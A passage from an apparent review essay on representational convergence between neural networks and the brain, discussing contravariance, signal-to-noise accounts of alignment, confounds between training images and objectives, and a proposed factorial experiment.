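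They then asked what would force a network into a representation that reflects its task. Requiring it to tolerate noise in its weights did, but requiring it to perform well on new data or to tolerate noisy inputs did not. For example, suppose a network with two layers and one weight in each must turn an input of 1 into an output of 4. The weights could be 2 and 2, or 8 and 0.5. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.01 to each weight gives an expected squared error of about 0.08 for the balanced pair and 0.64 for the unbalanced one. Noise in the input affects both pairs equally, because its effect depends only on the product of the weights.

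Braun and colleagues found related behaviour in ReLU networks that recognise handwritten digits. Adding idle units or rescaling existing ones left every answer unchanged but made the networks more sensitive to noisy weights. Yamins and Nayebi's minimality condition excludes idle and duplicate units, so the two papers don't conflict. Together they suggest that agreement needs a pressure towards economy or robustness as well as a hard task. Synapses are noisy, so brains may face such pressure, and training procedures often favour small weights. But Yamins and Nayebi only speculate that brains are close to minimal, since this would save energy. For artificial networks, they expect the ratio $m/d$ to be moderate or high because larger models keep improving, and they propose measuring it by pruning networks or retraining narrower ones.

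An earlier result from Chen and Bonner suggests that the ratio could be low. Most dimensions in their trained networks appeared in only one network, even among copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their starting weights. If the task had required most of these dimensions, more of them should have appeared in several networks. The comparison isn't exact, because Chen and Bonner counted tiny and large principal components equally, and a network may hardly use the tiny ones.

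In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks from neuroscience and found that networks with similar performance could differ strikingly in their internal workings. According to Yamins and Nayebi's summary of that work, harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar but their weights more different. The finding about activity is the best direct support for contravariance because the researchers varied task difficulty.

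But networks may also agree because they all learn in the same way. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity that could be linearly predicted from the activity of earlier ones. The later networks solved the same tasks by holding information in activity that kept changing, whereas most networks settle into stable states. Some of them did better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions. Ordinary training had evidently been finding one family of solutions among several, so agreement among trained networks doesn't prove that no other solution exists. These tasks are much simpler than recognising objects, however, and contravariance may still hold in vision.

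Yamins and Nayebi also infer that the search for the right measure of alignment is "a bit moot", because on hard tasks even a lenient measure forces a strict match. They make an exception for RSA, which depends on how many copies of a unit a layer contains. Suppose two units respond to a dog with 1 and 0, to a bus with 0 and 1, and to a mug with 1 and 1. The mug is equally far from the dog and the bus. If the layer contains nine copies of the first unit, the mug becomes three times as far from the bus as from the dog, although a regression would still extract the same information. They describe ways to remove this effect before comparing networks. The effect could explain some of the disagreements between RSA and regression, but the choice of measure still matters in the studies that have already used them.

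### The images inside the definition of a task

The shared input set Ω also makes it harder to use the theorems against the natural-image account. Whether a unit counts as used depends on whether these inputs push it across zero, and the error limit that defines $m$ applies to the same inputs. So $m$ measures how hard a particular objective is on a particular set of images, and changing either can change $m$.

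A network that has to tell animals from vehicles needs only a handful of units if every picture shows one of two dogs or one of two buses, in the same position on a grey background. It needs many more if the pictures are ordinary photographs, with animals half hidden in grass and vehicles at every angle. The objective is the same in both cases, so the whole increase comes from the images. Yamins and his co-workers relied on this in 2014 when they varied the position, size and background of their objects to make recognition difficult.

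A task's difficulty depends on both the images and the objective. A network that only has to report a photograph's average brightness needs very few units, however rich the photograph is. The theorems show that minimal networks have matching units when the combination of images and objective is demanding enough, but they can't show which of the two is responsible. Their conditions also don't involve the training images, so two networks trained on different photographs satisfy them equally well, provided both solve the task on Ω.

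### Agreement from clean data

*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) derives agreement between networks without appealing to task difficulty. It studied a very simple case in which each example was a list of 200 random numbers, and its target was a fixed weighted sum of them plus random noise. Two identical linear networks learned the same rule from separate sets of examples, and Umar and Laio then compared the networks' hidden responses.

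The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, compares the variance of the true weights with the variance of the noise, and α is the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs. Under simplifying assumptions that matched their simulations, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

$$\rho=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}} & \alpha>1\\[2ex]\dfrac{\alpha\,\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \alpha<1\end{cases}$$

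The formula gives these values:

| Examples per input (α) | SNR of 1 | SNR of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Cleaner data always make the networks more similar, but more data do so only after their similarity dips at α = 1. At that point, each network has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including the noise. Each fits different noise, so the networks end up with nothing in common.

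The same pattern appeared when Umar and Laio added a ReLU, except that agreement fell at the dip without vanishing. It also appeared in convolutional networks that learned to sort small photographs into ten classes. The more labels the researchers replaced with random ones, the less two networks agreed. Agreement didn't depend only on performance, since with plenty of examples, linear networks reached the same error whether their data was clean or noisy, but those with clean data agreed more.

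This result challenges contravariance, because networks can agree almost perfectly after learning a single weighted sum, which is as easy as tasks get. Agreement therefore doesn't require a hard task, although difficulty could still increase it. The result might also explain why Gokce and Schrimpf's architectures reached similar levels of brain alignment as their training sets grew.

This evidence supports the natural-image account less than it seems to. The inputs in the linear experiment were random numbers, so the networks can't have agreed because of structure in the input. They shared the rule connecting inputs to targets. In the experiment with photographs, agreement fell when the researchers corrupted the labels but kept the pictures natural. "Signal" here means a reliable relation between pictures and targets, so it involves both the images and the objective.

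Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, place the signal more firmly in the data. They model a network's response to an object $X$ as

$$f(X)=A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M\big)+\eta$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the object has, and it is the same for every network. $M$ lists how strongly a particular network weights each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of $A$ are the directions in which the network represents the attributes, and η is the error from learning with limited data.

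The model accounts for Gröger and colleagues' finding that networks agree more about which things are neighbours than about exact distances. Suppose a dog and a cat are both animals and furry, a snake is an animal but not furry, and a bus is neither. One network weights "animal" at 3 and "furry" at 1, and another does the reverse. If similarity is the dot product of the weighted attributes, the first network scores the dog's similarity to the cat at 10 and to the snake at 9, while the second scores them at 10 and 1. Both put the cat closest to the dog and the bus furthest away, but they differ on how close the snake is.

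Bangachev and colleagues tested the role of limited data using words, whose frequency they could measure. Language models and models that summarise text as lists of numbers agreed more about common words than rare ones. The shortfall for rarer words grew roughly as expected if noise is proportional to one over the square root of frequency, so that a word a hundred times as common has a tenth of the noise. They didn't test the counterpart in vision, whether networks agree more about common objects in photographs.

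Their signal also depends on which attributes are included. Every photograph has countless properties, and most networks ignore most of them. Even if the attributes exist in the world, something else has to select which ones a network represents, and in the model the training objective can do this by setting some weights in $M$ close to zero.

### Factors that hardly vary

A more basic problem with inferring causes from agreement is that a comparison shows only the effects of whatever differs between the things compared. If a farmer sows different seeds in identical soil, any differences in height will come from the seeds, even though none of the plants would have grown without the soil.

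The same arithmetic applies to networks. Suppose that a network's alignment $S$ depends on its images, $I$, and its objective, $O$, and that the two vary independently. Then

$$S=\beta_I I+\beta_O O,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(S)=\beta_I^2\,\mathrm{Var}(I)+\beta_O^2\,\mathrm{Var}(O)$$

The β terms measure how much each factor matters, but the share of variance a factor explains also depends on how much it varied in the sample. Suppose $\beta_I$ is 0.8 and $\beta_O$ is 0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.01 for the images and 0.2 for the objectives. The objective then accounts for about six times as much variance as the images, although a change of the same size in the images has eight times the effect.

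Studies in this literature nearly always use natural images. The 162 networks that Mahner and colleagues compared learned mostly from ImageNet, a larger version of it, two collections of captioned pictures from the web, and Taskonomy's building interiors. Almost all of these images are photographs, so the researchers were comparing one set of photographs with another when they concluded that training data don't explain universal dimensions. They also recalculated every network's universality with different test pictures, but these were photographs too, showing objects in cluttered rooms from odd angles. The ranking of the networks held up well, with a correlation of 0.81.

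Task difficulty may be just as constant, since few ready-made networks learned something trivial. A small effect from swapping one demanding objective for another therefore doesn't show that objectives are unimportant. The same reasoning applies to natural images when one photograph collection is swapped for another.

An invented example makes the point concrete. The cells of this table are alignment scores for four kinds of network that share an architecture:

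| Training images (invented scores) | Undemanding objective | Demanding objective |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial textures | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Natural photographs | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Most published networks belong in the bottom right cell. A researcher who compared fifty of them would find scores near 0.45 throughout and might conclude that neither factor matters. Someone who compared objectives on natural photographs would credit the objective with a gain of 0.30, and someone who compared images under the demanding objective would credit the images with a gain of 0.30. Both can't be right about the total, because the whole rise from the top left cell to the bottom right is only 0.35. Changing either factor alone adds 0.05, and the remaining 0.25 appears only when both change:

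$$0.45-0.15-0.15+0.10=0.25$$

Statisticians call this an interaction, and the bottom right cell alone isn't enough to detect it. If only the images mattered, both cells in the bottom row could be 0.45 and both in the top row 0.10. If only the objective mattered, the right column could be 0.45 and the left column 0.10. The networks that researchers usually study would score 0.45 in every case.

Some experiments have tested the images and the objective separately. Mehta and Bonner trained networks on natural photographs with an objective that ignored their content, while Raugel and colleagues used a demanding objective with satellite or microscope images. Both combinations matched higher visual cortex less well than learning about the content of everyday photographs did, which counts against the idea that either factor is enough on its own. But the two studies used different architectures,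 objectives and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable.

Aw and colleagues came closer because they found an interaction, in which switching to children's video hurt one kind of network much more than the other. But both collections were natural film, so the comparison covers only part of the range.

### A factorial experiment

To separate the accounts, researchers would have to train networks on every combination of images, objective and architecture (a factorial design). The images might be everyday photographs, satellite pictures, noise with the same power spectrum as photographs, and drawings of abstract shapes, in equal numbers. The objectives would have to work without human labels, because noise contains no objects to label. They could be matching altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden parts, reproducing the whole picture, and reporting its average brightness.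 With two architectures, and five networks trained from different random starting points for each combination, the total is 4 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 160 networks. This is feasible, since Gokce and Schrimpf trained several times as many.

The brain recordings need as much variety as the training images, so that the test pictures don't favour the networks that learned from photographs. Researchers would also need to report both RSA and regression, as the two have disagreed so often. For each measure, they could then divide the scores into separate effects and an interaction:

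$$S_{ij}=\mu+I_i+O_j+(IO)_{ij}+\text{error}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score, $I_i$ the effect of image type $i$, $O_j$ the effect of objective $j$, and $(IO)_{ij}$ the part that depends on their particular pairing. The natural-image account predicts large differences between image types and small ones between sensible objectives. A version of the task account in which only the objective matters predicts the reverse. Adding random errors to some networks' training targets would test the signal-to-noise account, which predicts that the errors reduce agreement between networks even if the images and the difficulty of the objective stay the same.

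The contravariance principle is harder to test this way, because it applies whether the difficulty comes from the images or the objective. Researchers would need to estimate the difficulty of each combination of images and objective, for instance by retraining networks with narrower and narrower layers until they failed. Noise complicates this, since no network can predict the hidden part of a random picture well, and a task that no network can do isn't hard in the relevant sense. For the combinations that networks can learn, the principle predicts that alignment will rise with the number of units required. If everyday photographs still led to better alignment than satellite pictures at the same estimated difficulty, and did so for brain responses to both kinds of picture, difficulty alone wouldn't explain the photographs' advantage.
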